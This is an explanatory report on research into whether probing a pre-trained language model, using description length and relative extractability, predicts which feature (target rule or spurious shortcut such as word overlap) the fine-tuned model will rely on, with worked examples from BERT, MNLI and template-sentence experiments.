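# Predicting which features a fine-tuned language model will use

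## Features, fine-tuning and probes

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as sentences with the correct labels. Those examples rarely determine the behaviour fully, because several properties of the inputs may predict the labels equally well. A model that relies on the wrong property performs well until it receives inputs for which the properties predict different labels. This report covers research on whether measurements of the pre-trained model can predict which property the fine-tuned model will rely on.

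The question grew out of a puzzle about BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Google pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of English to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another (*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 2019). BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, and its failures are not a guide to what current models get wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs of sentences. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. BERT labelled 84% of ordinary test pairs correctly. McCoy and colleagues then used templates to generate a harder test, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid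 the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words, does not. Among pairs that tested word overlap in this general form, BERT labelled 95% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 16% of the others, and guessing would have given 50% on each. BERT got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Online workers who took a sample of the whole test did about equally well on the entailed pairs (75%) and the rest (77%), so their mistakes did not come from relying on word overlap.

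BERT could have learned the rule "full overlap means entailment" from the MNLI training data. Of the training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 were entailments and 261 were not, so the rule held for about 90% of them.

Oddly, BERT seemed to have the information it needed to do better. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) had trained small classifiers to recover grammatical and semantic information from the model's internal state. One task was to identify who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed. Using the smaller version of BERT, the classifier scored 91.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false answers. A classifier that saw only context-free versions of the same words scored 75.4. A model that can tell pusher from pushed should be able to tell that "the lawyer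 followed the judge" does not entail "the judge followed the lawyer". In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) therefore asked why a model would prefer a weak feature to a stronger one when both were available and the training data supported both.

McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors mostly to the training set. They thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased the grammatical information, since MNLI is so much smaller than the pre-training text. When they added 30,000 template examples to the training set, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT got practically the whole template test right, so the same network could follow the correct rule when the data contained enough evidence for it.

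### Rules that the data leave open

In this literature, a feature is a property of an input that a model can represent and base its output on, such as "contains a negation word". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, instead calls such a property a concept and uses "feature" for the structure inside the network that carries it.

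Lovering and colleagues define a target feature as one from which the correct label follows for every possible input, inside the training data and outside it. Any other feature is spurious. The spurious features that cause trouble are those that go with the label in training and part from it elsewhere. With one target feature and one spurious feature, every example falls into one of four kinds. In the sentence-inference case the target feature is that the premise really entails the hypothesis, and the spurious feature is full word overlap:

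| Kind of example | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| Neither feature | The actor paid the judge. | The doctor slept. | No |
| Spurious only | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |
| Target only | The actor paid the judge. | Someone gave the judge money. | Yes |

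A training set that contains only "both" and "neither" examples is ambiguous. It leaves two of the four combinations of features unlabeled, and each could be labeled yes or no, so four rules fit the data perfectly: answer yes when the target feature is present, when the spurious feature is present, when both are, or when at least one is. More examples of the same two kinds would not narrow the choice. Adding spurious-only examples would rule out the second and fourth rules. The first and third would remain, and they disagree only on target-only examples.

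Real sentences have many more than two features, and the training data doesn't show the right label for any combination it leaves out. No finite training set contains every possible sentence, so some other rule always fits the whole set but differs from the intended rule on other sentences. A model can also keep a rule despite counterexamples by learning exceptions to it. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that went against word overlap, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could keep the overlap rule and add a second rule that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. Only the other 128 pairs would then count against the overlap rule.

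The repair by McCoy and colleagues had the same problem. In one version of the experiment, the added examples included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had labelled all of the entailed passives correctly before the repair, but afterwards it got every one wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed", which fit the added examples as well as the rule McCoy and colleagues intended.

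Examples on which the candidate features disagree are called disambiguating examples. Lovering and colleagues measure how much of this kind of evidence a training set holds by its spurious-only rate:

$$\text{spurious-only rate} = \frac{\text{number of spurious-only examples}}{\text{number of training examples}}$$

Two such examples in a training set of ten give a rate of 0.2. For full word overlap in MNLI, the rate is 261 in 392,702, or about 0.07%. MNLI doesn't fit the scheme exactly, because it also contains target-only pairs, which Lovering and colleagues leave out of their training sets. A model that called a pair entailed only when the words overlapped would not have reached 84% on the ordinary test, so BERT presumably learned a mixture of rules from MNLI and used overlap to decide the overlapping pairs.

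A learner's inductive bias is its preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Every learner has one, since without it there would be no basis for labelling new inputs. A learner can also fail to use a rule because it cannot represent it. One of the other models that McCoy and colleagues tested ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". After the 30,000 extra examples, it still labelled only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs correctly. The extra examples corrected BERT's earlier failure, which shows that BERT could represent the right rule but had preferred another.

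In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue that inductive bias belongs to the result of pre-training as much as to the type of model or the training method, where textbooks usually place it. They reason that people pre-train models in the hope of needing fewer examples for each later task, and that a suitable inductive bias reduces the number needed. They treat the pre-trained model and a classifier on top of it as one learner, and score it by the probability it gives to a task's correct labels before training on any of them, averaged over the classifier's possible settings. The score is low if the learner is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labellings. The simplest learner that still explains the labels scores highest, which is a version of Occam's razor.

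### Probes

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In the smaller version of BERT, each of the 12 layers produces 768 numbers per piece. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from the activations.

Tenney and colleagues gave the probe only the activations for the words in question, such as a verb and one noun phrase, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. They also froze BERT's parameters while training the probe. Otherwise, training could have changed BERT's representations to suit the probe, and the results would no longer have described the pre-trained model.

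High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving each word a random label in place of its part of speech. They trained the same kinds of probe on the real and random labels, using activations from ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, which it could only have memorised word by word. A linear probe, which has much less capacity to memorise, reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore much stronger evidence about ELMo, even though the other probe scored almost the same.

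*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies versions of this check to probes of two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports each probe's margin over its control.

Even when a probe passes the check, the model may not use the feature the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information that no later step of the computation uses. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained linear probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a pair had full word overlap, on data where guessing gives 50%. The probe was right 77.4% of the time on the pre-trained model and 88.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They then tried several training methods meant to stop a model from relying on overlap. On pairs where overlap misleads,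 the best of the resulting models was right 75.3% of the time, against 38.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. The probe was right 93.6% of the time on that model, so the model represented overlap more clearly even though it relied on it less. Experiments with different amounts of pre-training similarly found that models learn to represent grammatical features well before they prefer them.

The scores also don't show which of BERT's two features was easier. A linear probe found overlap with 77.4% accuracy, and the probe of Tenney and colleagues found semantic roles with an F1 of 91.3, but the tasks had different label sets, baselines and probes. Taken at face value, the higher score for roles would even suggest that BERT should have preferred them. A fair comparison needs a common scale for how much work each feature takes to learn.

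### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of how easily labels can be predicted from a model's activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's activations for a list of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits she needs, because Bob can work out more of the labels himself. The number of bits she needs is the description length of the labels, often called MDL, for minimum description length.

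The rule for the cost is that a label to which the shared probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one predicted with probability 0.93 costs about 0.1 bits, and one that the probe had thought very unlikely costs several. Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so the two of them build it up as they go:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with no help from a probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
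2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent up to then, and continue until the list is finished.

Let *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₛ be the number of labels sent by the end of each of the *S* blocks, and let *p*ᵢ be the probe trained on the first *n*ᵢ of them. The total is

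$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where *x*ⱼ stands for the activations of example *j* and *y*ⱼ for its label. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks that ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%, so that the early blocks show what a probe can learn from very little.

A toy case with 16 binary labels, sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8, shows how the sum works. Each label in the first block takes 1 bit to send, whatever the feature is. Feature A is easy, so the probe has half learned it after four examples and is nearly always right after eight. Feature B is hard, and the probe learns nothing about it from four examples.

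| Block | Labels | Feature A, bits per label | Feature A, total | Feature B, bits per label | Feature B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| All | 16 | | 6.8 | | 14.4 |

With a few thousand more labels, the probes for A and B might both reach 99% accuracy, and accuracy would no longer distinguish them. B's description length would still be longer by the extra bits needed to encode its earlier labels.

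Extractability is the ease with which a pre-trained model can learn a feature, and a low description length means high extractability. To compare two competing features, Lovering and colleagues divide one length by the other:

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL(spurious feature)}}{\text{MDL(target feature)}}$$

If A is the spurious feature and B the target, the ratio is 6.8 / 14.4, or 0.47. A value below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to learn. If the roles were reversed, the ratio would be 2.1, meaning the target is easier to learn. The comparison makes sense only if both lengths cover the same number of examples and the same number of possible labels, since longer lists take more bits to send.

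Description length distinguishes real labels from Hewitt and Liang's random ones better than accuracy does. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 96.3% on the random labels and only 93.7% on real parts of speech. The real labels had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302, because a probe has to memorise the random labels one word at a time and so improves slowly. For that layer, accuracy ranked the random labels above the real ones in eight out of ten probe designs, and description length did so in none. Description length is also closely related to the score that Immer and colleagues use. If Alice sent one label at a time and averaged over all settings of the probe, her total would be minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that Immer and colleagues compute. Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to consider description length, and *Enhancing Understanding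 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it for probing.

Lovering and colleagues let all of the pre-trained model's parameters change while it learned each feature, instead of freezing the model and training a small probe on top. Their description lengths therefore measure how quickly the whole network learns a feature, which is closer to fine-tuning but gives less direct evidence about what the original activations contained. Some of their totals were higher than the length needed to send every label without a probe, because a network trained on a handful of examples can assign high probability to wrong labels in the next block. Even so, they found that relative extractability correlated with the amount of evidence a model needed before it used the target feature, though they did not show that one caused the other.

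## The 2021 test of extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues proposed that relative extractability and the share of spurious-only examples in the training set together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. If the target feature is much harder for the pre-trained model to learn than the spurious one, the model should need many of these counterexamples before it stops relying on the spurious feature, but it should need few or none if the target is easier.

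The main outcome measure was the spurious-only error, a model's error rate on test examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature. A model that answers yes whenever it detects the spurious feature gets all of these wrong. An earlier version of the paper also summarized each pair of features with one number, the lowest spurious-only rate at which the model's F-score (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) on the test set passed 0.99. That rate is roughly the amount of evidence the model needed before it followed the target feature almost without exception. The final version moved this measure to an appendix and instead used the F-score averaged over all the rates, which is easier to understand and doesn't depend on a cutoff.

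Both numbers measure only behaviour. In this work, a model "uses" a feature if its answers agree with the feature, regardless of what the network computes to reach them.

### Number sequences

It is hard to vary one feature of a real sentence without changing others, so Lovering and colleagues started with sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The learner was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads its input one item at a time. It had no pre-training, so extractability here only means how easily a new network learns the feature. The spurious feature was always that the number 2 occurs somewhere in the sequence. They tried four target features (the examples show five numbers instead of ten):

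| Target feature | Example | MDL of target (kilobits) | MDL of spurious feature (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

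The gap between the first row and the others is probably due to how many symbols each rule involves. To detect a 1, the network has to learn about only one symbol, which occurs in half of its training sequences. The rule "the first and last numbers are the same" can involve any of 50,000 numbers, and if they occur about equally often, each comes first in only about four of the 200,000 training sequences.

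Half of those sequences had both features and half had neither. Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with counterexamples, which had only the spurious feature. They trained a network on each version and tested it on 1,000 sequences of each of the four kinds. When the target was "the number 1 occurs", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training set, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. When the target was "the first and last numbers are the same", it still failed when counterexamples were a large part of the training set.

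This result fits the hypothesis but is only a coarse test of it. Three of the four ratios are within a factor of about two of each other and the fourth is hundreds of times larger, so the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three hard ones. The final version of the paper acknowledges that more features with wider variation would make the result more solid. The exact lengths for the hard targets also deserve little weight, since two of them exceed the 200 kilobits needed to encode the labels without a probe.

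The networks with hard targets eventually learned to label the "both" sequences correctly, but not the target-only ones. They may have learned to answer yes only when both features are present, a rule that spurious-only examples cannot exclude.

### Twenty pairs of features in English

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to separate acceptable from unacceptable English sentences, which they generated from templates. The target feature was always that the sentence obeys one of three grammatical rules:

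- **Subject-verb agreement.** "The girls are playing" is acceptable and "the girls is playing" is not.
- **Negative polarity.** Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negation that covers them. "No girl ever played" is acceptable and "a girl ever played" is not.
- **Filler-gap dependencies.** A verb such as "recognized" normally needs an object, but a word like "what" earlier in the sentence can stand in for it. "I know what you recognized" is acceptable and "I know that you recognized" is not.

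They paired each rule with several superficial cues, such as sentence length, verb tense or the presence of certain words. In one negative polarity pair, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has the cue and obeys the rule, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has the cue and breaks the rule, because the "not" is inside the relative clause and does not cover "ever". These pairs, with variations in sentence complexity, gave 20 training sets: seven for agreement, four for negative polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences.

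The researchers started each training set with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, then added spurious-only sentences at the same seven rates as before. At this size, a rate of 0.1% means two sentences. They repeated every run with three random seeds. They tested BERT, RoBERTa (which has BERT's design but more pre-training), OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5. For comparison, they also tested an LSTM whose only pre-trained part was its word vectors, which came from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors from 2014.

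These models are all far smaller than the models of 2026. Lovering and colleagues also attached a classifier to each one, whereas developers now mostly fine-tune models to write their answers. We therefore can't assume that current systems would need the same percentages of counterexamples.

One of the agreement pairs shows how the test runs from probe to outcome. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the verb agrees with the noun just before it. In sentences of the form they used, the three kinds of example look like this:

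| Kind of example | Sentence | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | The teachers of the lawyers greet the handyman. | Yes |
| Neither feature | The teachers of the lawyers greets the handyman. | No |
| Spurious only | The teacher of the lawyers greet the handyman. | No |

To measure the spurious feature, they trained BERT to tell spurious-only sentences from "neither" sentences. The verb disagrees with its subject in both groups, so only agreement with the nearest noun separates them. The description length was 305 bits. To measure the target feature, they trained BERT to tell spurious-only sentences from "both" sentences, where only agreement with the subject differs. This time the description length was 113 bits. The ratio is 305 / 113, or 2.7, so BERT learned the correct rule more easily than the shortcut.

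Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the ambiguous data. These data contain no spurious-only sentences, so the subject and the nearest noun always match in number. The two rules therefore give the same labels, and the training data favour neither. The researchers report that for pairs with high ratios, the models still got the spurious-only test sentences right. This pair had the highest ratio of any they kept in BERT's final results.

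For the pair with the negation word, BERT needed 46 bits for the cue and 225 for the rule, a ratio of 0.20. At ratios this low, models kept making spurious-only errors until counterexamples made up a much larger share of the training set.

The ratio depends on the model as well as on the pair. These are the values for five of the pairs, worked out from the description lengths in the paper:

| Rule and competing cue | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 | GPT-2 | GloVe LSTM |
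|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement; verb agrees with nearest noun | 2.70 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Agreement; noun before verb is singular | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Filler-gap; main verb is in the past tense | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Negative polarity; contains a negation word | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Filler-gap; sentence is longer | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

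For GPT-2, unlike the other four models, the nearest-noun shortcut was easier to extract than the correct rule. But when the sentences had more nouns between subject and verb, GPT-2's ratio for the same two features was 1.44. A ratio slightly above or below 1 is therefore a weak basis for a prediction.

### How well the ratio predicted the outcome

Lovering and colleagues summarised the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two measures rank the feature pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. If the hypothesis is right, a higher ratio should go with a higher average F-score and a lower rate of counterexamples needed. An asterisk marks values in the final version that were not statistically significant.

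| Model | Ratio and average F-score | Difference in MDL and average F-score | Ratio and lowest sufficient rate | The same, in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.71 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.29* | −0.50 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.14* | 0.10* | −0.48* | −0.58 |

The two versions of the paper probably differ because the final one leaves out any pair for which the model could not learn each feature on its own to 90% accuracy. For the four larger models, this removed two of the 20 pairs. They were presumably the two that combined filler-gap sentences with a cue about plural nouns, since BERT needed over 3,000 bits for that cue and at most 319 for any other. The exclusion was reasonable, since it is unsurprising that a model would not use a shortcut it can barely learn. Removing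 them weakened the results somewhat, and GPT-2's correlation with the lowest sufficient rate is no longer distinguishable from chance.

The result for the four larger models is still fairly strong on the average F-score, but probe accuracy had no predictive power, with or without the two pairs. The models could learn nearly all the features to high accuracy, so accuracy hardly distinguished one feature from another. How quickly the models learned each feature mattered instead.

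If features compete, the comparison between them should predict more than the difficulty of either one. T5 doesn't fit this well. The description length of its target feature predicted the average F-score better (−0.91) than the ratio of the two features' description lengths did (0.57), and the length of the spurious feature was almost irrelevant (0.04). RoBERTa showed nearly the opposite pattern, with 0.80 for the spurious feature and −0.26 for the target. T5's results support the simpler claim that a model needs more evidence to adopt a harder rule, and give less support to the claim that two features compete. Lovering and colleagues had trouble training T5 in its normal text-to-text form and gave it a simple classifier instead. That may be why it needed more counterexamples than BERT, and its results may reflect that choice more than the model itself.

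The GloVe model learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, and for most of these it needed a training set in which half the sentences were counterexamples. This left too little variation in the outcome to predict.

The pairs are also not all independent data points. The 20 training sets share three target rules and a handful of cues, and several differ only in sentence complexity. A peculiarity of negative polarity, for example, would affect four points at once.

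A more basic problem is that the English test sets contained no target-only sentences. Lovering and colleagues explain that these are often impossible to write. For example, "ever" is acceptable only in contexts created by a limited list of trigger words such as "no", so a correct sentence always contains some word the model could memorise. They acknowledge that they could have written target-only sentences for some agreement pairs, and that this would have strengthened their case. Without such sentences, a model that labels a sentence acceptable only when it has both the correct grammar and the cue would get a perfect score. The models that did well with no counterexamples were clearly not relying on the shortcut alone, but they may still have used it.

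The lack of target-only sentences also explains why they measured the target feature by comparing sentences that contain both features with spurious-only sentences. They checked this substitute on the number sequences, where they could measure the target directly. The two methods ranked the four targets in the same order, but for the hardest one, the direct method gave 607 kilobits and the substitute gave 398.

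Finally, Lovering and colleagues did not compare description lengths for word overlap and entailment on MNLI, the case that prompted their experiment. About 0.07% of MNLI's training pairs go against the overlap rule, which is less than the smallest non-zero rate they tested. If overlap is much easier for BERT to learn than entailment, we would expect the failures that McCoy and colleagues found, given these results, but that condition remains untested.

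### How far the probe differs from fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues update the whole model during probing, so their probe is in effect a series of small fine-tuning runs, each on more of the data than the last. One could object that the experiment uses fine-tuning to predict fine-tuning.

The objection is partly right. To learn the target in the probe, the model has to separate "both" from spurious-only sentences, which is also the hard part of the task once the training set contains counterexamples. A model that is slow at this in one setting will also be slow at it in the other. That may explain a good part of the correlation, especially for T5, where most of the predictive power came from the target's description length.

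Extractability does not explain everything, because the probe never makes the model choose between features. It teaches one feature at a time, on data where the other is constant. In the ambiguous training set, both features predict the label perfectly, so a model that can learn the target feature to high accuracy could still ignore it if the other feature is easier to learn. Lovering and colleagues describe this as one feature hiding another, and they conclude that fine-tuning may fail to uncover a feature that is not extractable enough after pre-training. In their English experiments, though, all four larger models eventually learned to use the target feature in all 20 pairs, given enough counterexamples.

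Using the method to make practical forecasts takes a lot of work. Someone has to think of both features in advance, build labelled examples that separate them, and train the model repeatedly on growing parts of that data. Once those examples exist, it would usually be simpler to fine-tune the model and test it on them directly. The experiment is mainly useful to science, because it connects what a model can easily learn with what it does.

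Pre-training may not be responsible for the connection. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes feature use. Each correlation compares different pairs of features within one model, and some features may be hard for any network. Their description lengths give some reason to suspect this, because sentence length was far easier than the filler-gap rule for all five models, including the LSTM, in which only the word vectors were pre-trained. If pre-training were the main influence, the models' orderings of the pairs would probably differ more than they do.

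They suggest testing this by first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes a grammatical feature more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. Another way to hold the features constant is to compare models that differ only in the random seed of their pre-training.

### Debiased models that represent the bias more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov's results seem to contradict the idea that models use features that are easy to extract. Their debiased versions of BERT relied less on word overlap than an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, yet a probe could detect overlap from them more accurately.

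They also measured description length and reported it as compression, which is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract. For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.9 in the pre-trained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.8 in the debiased model that did best on the pairs where overlap misleads. They compared several debiasing methods on three datasets, with three kinds of shortcut. In six of the seven combinations they tried, the methods that improved behaviour most also tended to make the shortcut easier to extract, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. In the seventh, negation words on MNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are rough.

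The pattern also appeared within a single method. Debiased focal loss first trains a weak model that picks up the shortcut, and then gives each training example a weight of

$$(1 - p)^{\gamma}$$

where *p* is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct label and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01. One where the shortcut gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, word overlap became steadily easier to extract.

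The conflict with Lovering and colleagues mostly disappears because the two groups measured extractability at different times. The 2021 hypothesis concerns the model before fine-tuning. The extractability of overlap was identical for the ordinary and debiased models at that stage, since they all started from the same pre-trained BERT. Their training differed. The weights used in debiasing make the examples that fit the shortcut count for less and the counterexamples count for more, which has much the same effect as raising the spurious-only rate. On this reading, debiasing changed the evidence, and the models relied less on overlap, as the hypothesis predicts.

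It is less clear why overlap should become easier to extract. A model may have to recognise overlapping pairs in order to process them differently. For example, a model that has learned to check the word order when all the words match needs to represent whether they match. Mendelson and Belinkov don't test this explanation, but they found on nine standard probing tasks that more general grammatical information was about as easy to extract after debiasing as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the increase was fairly specific to the shortcut.

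The extractability of the target feature was not measured, so it is unknown how the ratio changed. Even so, a developer who took a rise in extractability after fine-tuning as a sign that debiasing had failed would often have been wrong.

### Real questions with several shortcuts

The 2021 test used template sentences with one shortcut at a time, which differ greatly from ordinary training data. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) applied the test's two factors to existing reading-comprehension datasets, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the test to a different training method.

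In two of the datasets Shinoda and colleagues used, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the model has to pick out the answer from a passage. They looked at three shortcuts: take the answer from the first sentence, take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or take the only name or phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions for which only one worked or none did. Both models did best when the first-sentence shortcut was the one that worked. They also scored higher when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

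The description lengths matched this preference in most cases. On NaturalQuestions, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits for a set of questions that only the first-sentence shortcut could solve, and about 12 for each of the other shortcuts' sets. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which preferred the first-sentence shortcut even though word matching had the shortest description, at 3.7 kilobits against 4.2 for the first sentence.

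In the multiple-choice datasets, one shortcut was a single word whose presence in an option correlated with whether that option was right ("and", in the RACE dataset). The other was to choose the option with the most words in common with the passage and question. Early in training the models relied more on word overlap, but by the end they relied more on the single word, which had the shorter description (0.5 kilobits against 4.2 for BERT on RACE). Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models of this type may be able to recognise overlap from the start, while learning which word matters in a particular dataset takes hundreds of training steps. Description length is a total over the whole of training, so it does not show this change of order. A prediction based on it could therefore be right for a fully trained model but wrong for one whose training stopped early.

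Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of counterexamples, and found that the easier a shortcut was to learn, the *fewer* counterexamples the model needed. This seems to contradict the 2021 paper, but the two papers define success differently. Lovering and colleagues asked when a model gets practically everything right. Shinoda and colleagues asked when it does equally well on the questions that the shortcut solves and the ones that it doesn't, and those two groups of real questions may not be equally difficult. A question whose answer is in the third sentence need not be harder than one whose answer is in the first. But a question that shares few words with the relevant sentence probably is harder, even for a model with no shortcuts, so a gap would remain however many counterexamples the model saw. Shinoda and colleagues did find that for the less learnable shortcuts, changing the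 share of counterexamples was not enough to remove the gap. This explanation is a guess, but it would make the two results compatible. It also suggests that, on natural data, there is no single answer to how much evidence a model needs until someone has controlled for how hard the examples are.

### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Lovering and colleagues concluded from their results that researchers can treat probes as measurements of a pre-trained model's inductive bias. They proposed that a model represents a feature well enough when the feature is as available to the model as surface properties of the text are. If a model can identify who did what to whom as easily as it can identify which words are present, it may need little or no extra evidence to learn rules about meaning rather than rules about surface properties.

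Immer and colleagues arrived at a similar view from theory. Their score is based on the probability that a learner gives to the correct labels before training. They applied it to whole representations and found that fastText, a simple set of word vectors, has a better inductive bias than BERT for some tasks. A representation can contain more information than another and still be a worse starting point for a particular task.

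Their framework also gives a reason to subtract description lengths instead of dividing them. Take an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen only ambiguous examples and must now label a set of examples on which the two features disagree. Suppose that each description length covers all of these inputs, old and new, with labels that follow one feature throughout. The labels on the ambiguous examples are the same either way, so their cost cancels out, and

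$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{new labels follow the target})}{P(\text{new labels follow the spurious feature})} = \text{MDL(spurious)} - \text{MDL(target)}$$

If the spurious feature takes 10 bits more than the target, the learner favours the target by odds of about 1,000 to 1. The odds depend on the difference between the two lengths, not their ratio, so lengths of 20 and 10 bits would give the same odds as lengths of 510 and 500.

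Fine-tuned networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and Lovering and colleagues measured each feature on a separate set of examples, so their numbers don't translate directly into odds. Still, the difference in description length predicted the average F-score better than the ratio did for BERT, T5 and GPT-2, and only slightly worse for RoBERTa. For BERT, the correlation was 0.96 with the difference and 0.79 with the ratio. Lovering and colleagues seem to have chosen the ratio for convenience, and a test designed today might do better without it.

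Immer and colleagues' score has a clear meaning for a specified learner, but it is a property of a representation and a task, and they did not use it to predict which of two features a fine-tuned model would follow. Lovering and colleagues' measure has weaker foundations, but it has predicted model behaviour.

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) predicted how accurate models would be after fine-tuning, which is easy to confuse with predicting which features they will use. They took five pre-trained models and made 20 more by further training four of them on scrambled Wikipedia text for various lengths of time. They probed every layer of each model for seven properties of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural, and used the probes' accuracies to predict how well each model would do after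 fine-tuning on six standard language tasks. With the best three probe results for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with random numbers in their place.

Those figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Each model gave 84 probe results, and Zhu and colleagues searched all 95,284 possible sets of three for the best one, with only 25 models to fit. The random baseline apparently was not given a similar search. They used cross-validation, testing each prediction on models left out of the fit, but choosing the best of so many combinations can still favour lucky ones. The method does save computing time. The probes needed less than one hour on a graphics processor and a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, compared with about 30 graphics-processor hours for the fine-tuning.

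Probe accuracy was useful to Zhu and colleagues but not to Lovering and colleagues, which makes sense because they were predicting different things. A damaged model loses grammatical information and also does worse on the tasks, so its probe accuracy and task scores fall together. But Zhu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on held-out examples from the same datasets, where a shortcut usually works as well as the intended rule. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs but labeled only 16% of the misleading overlap pairs correctly, so even a perfect prediction of the first score would not have predicted the second.

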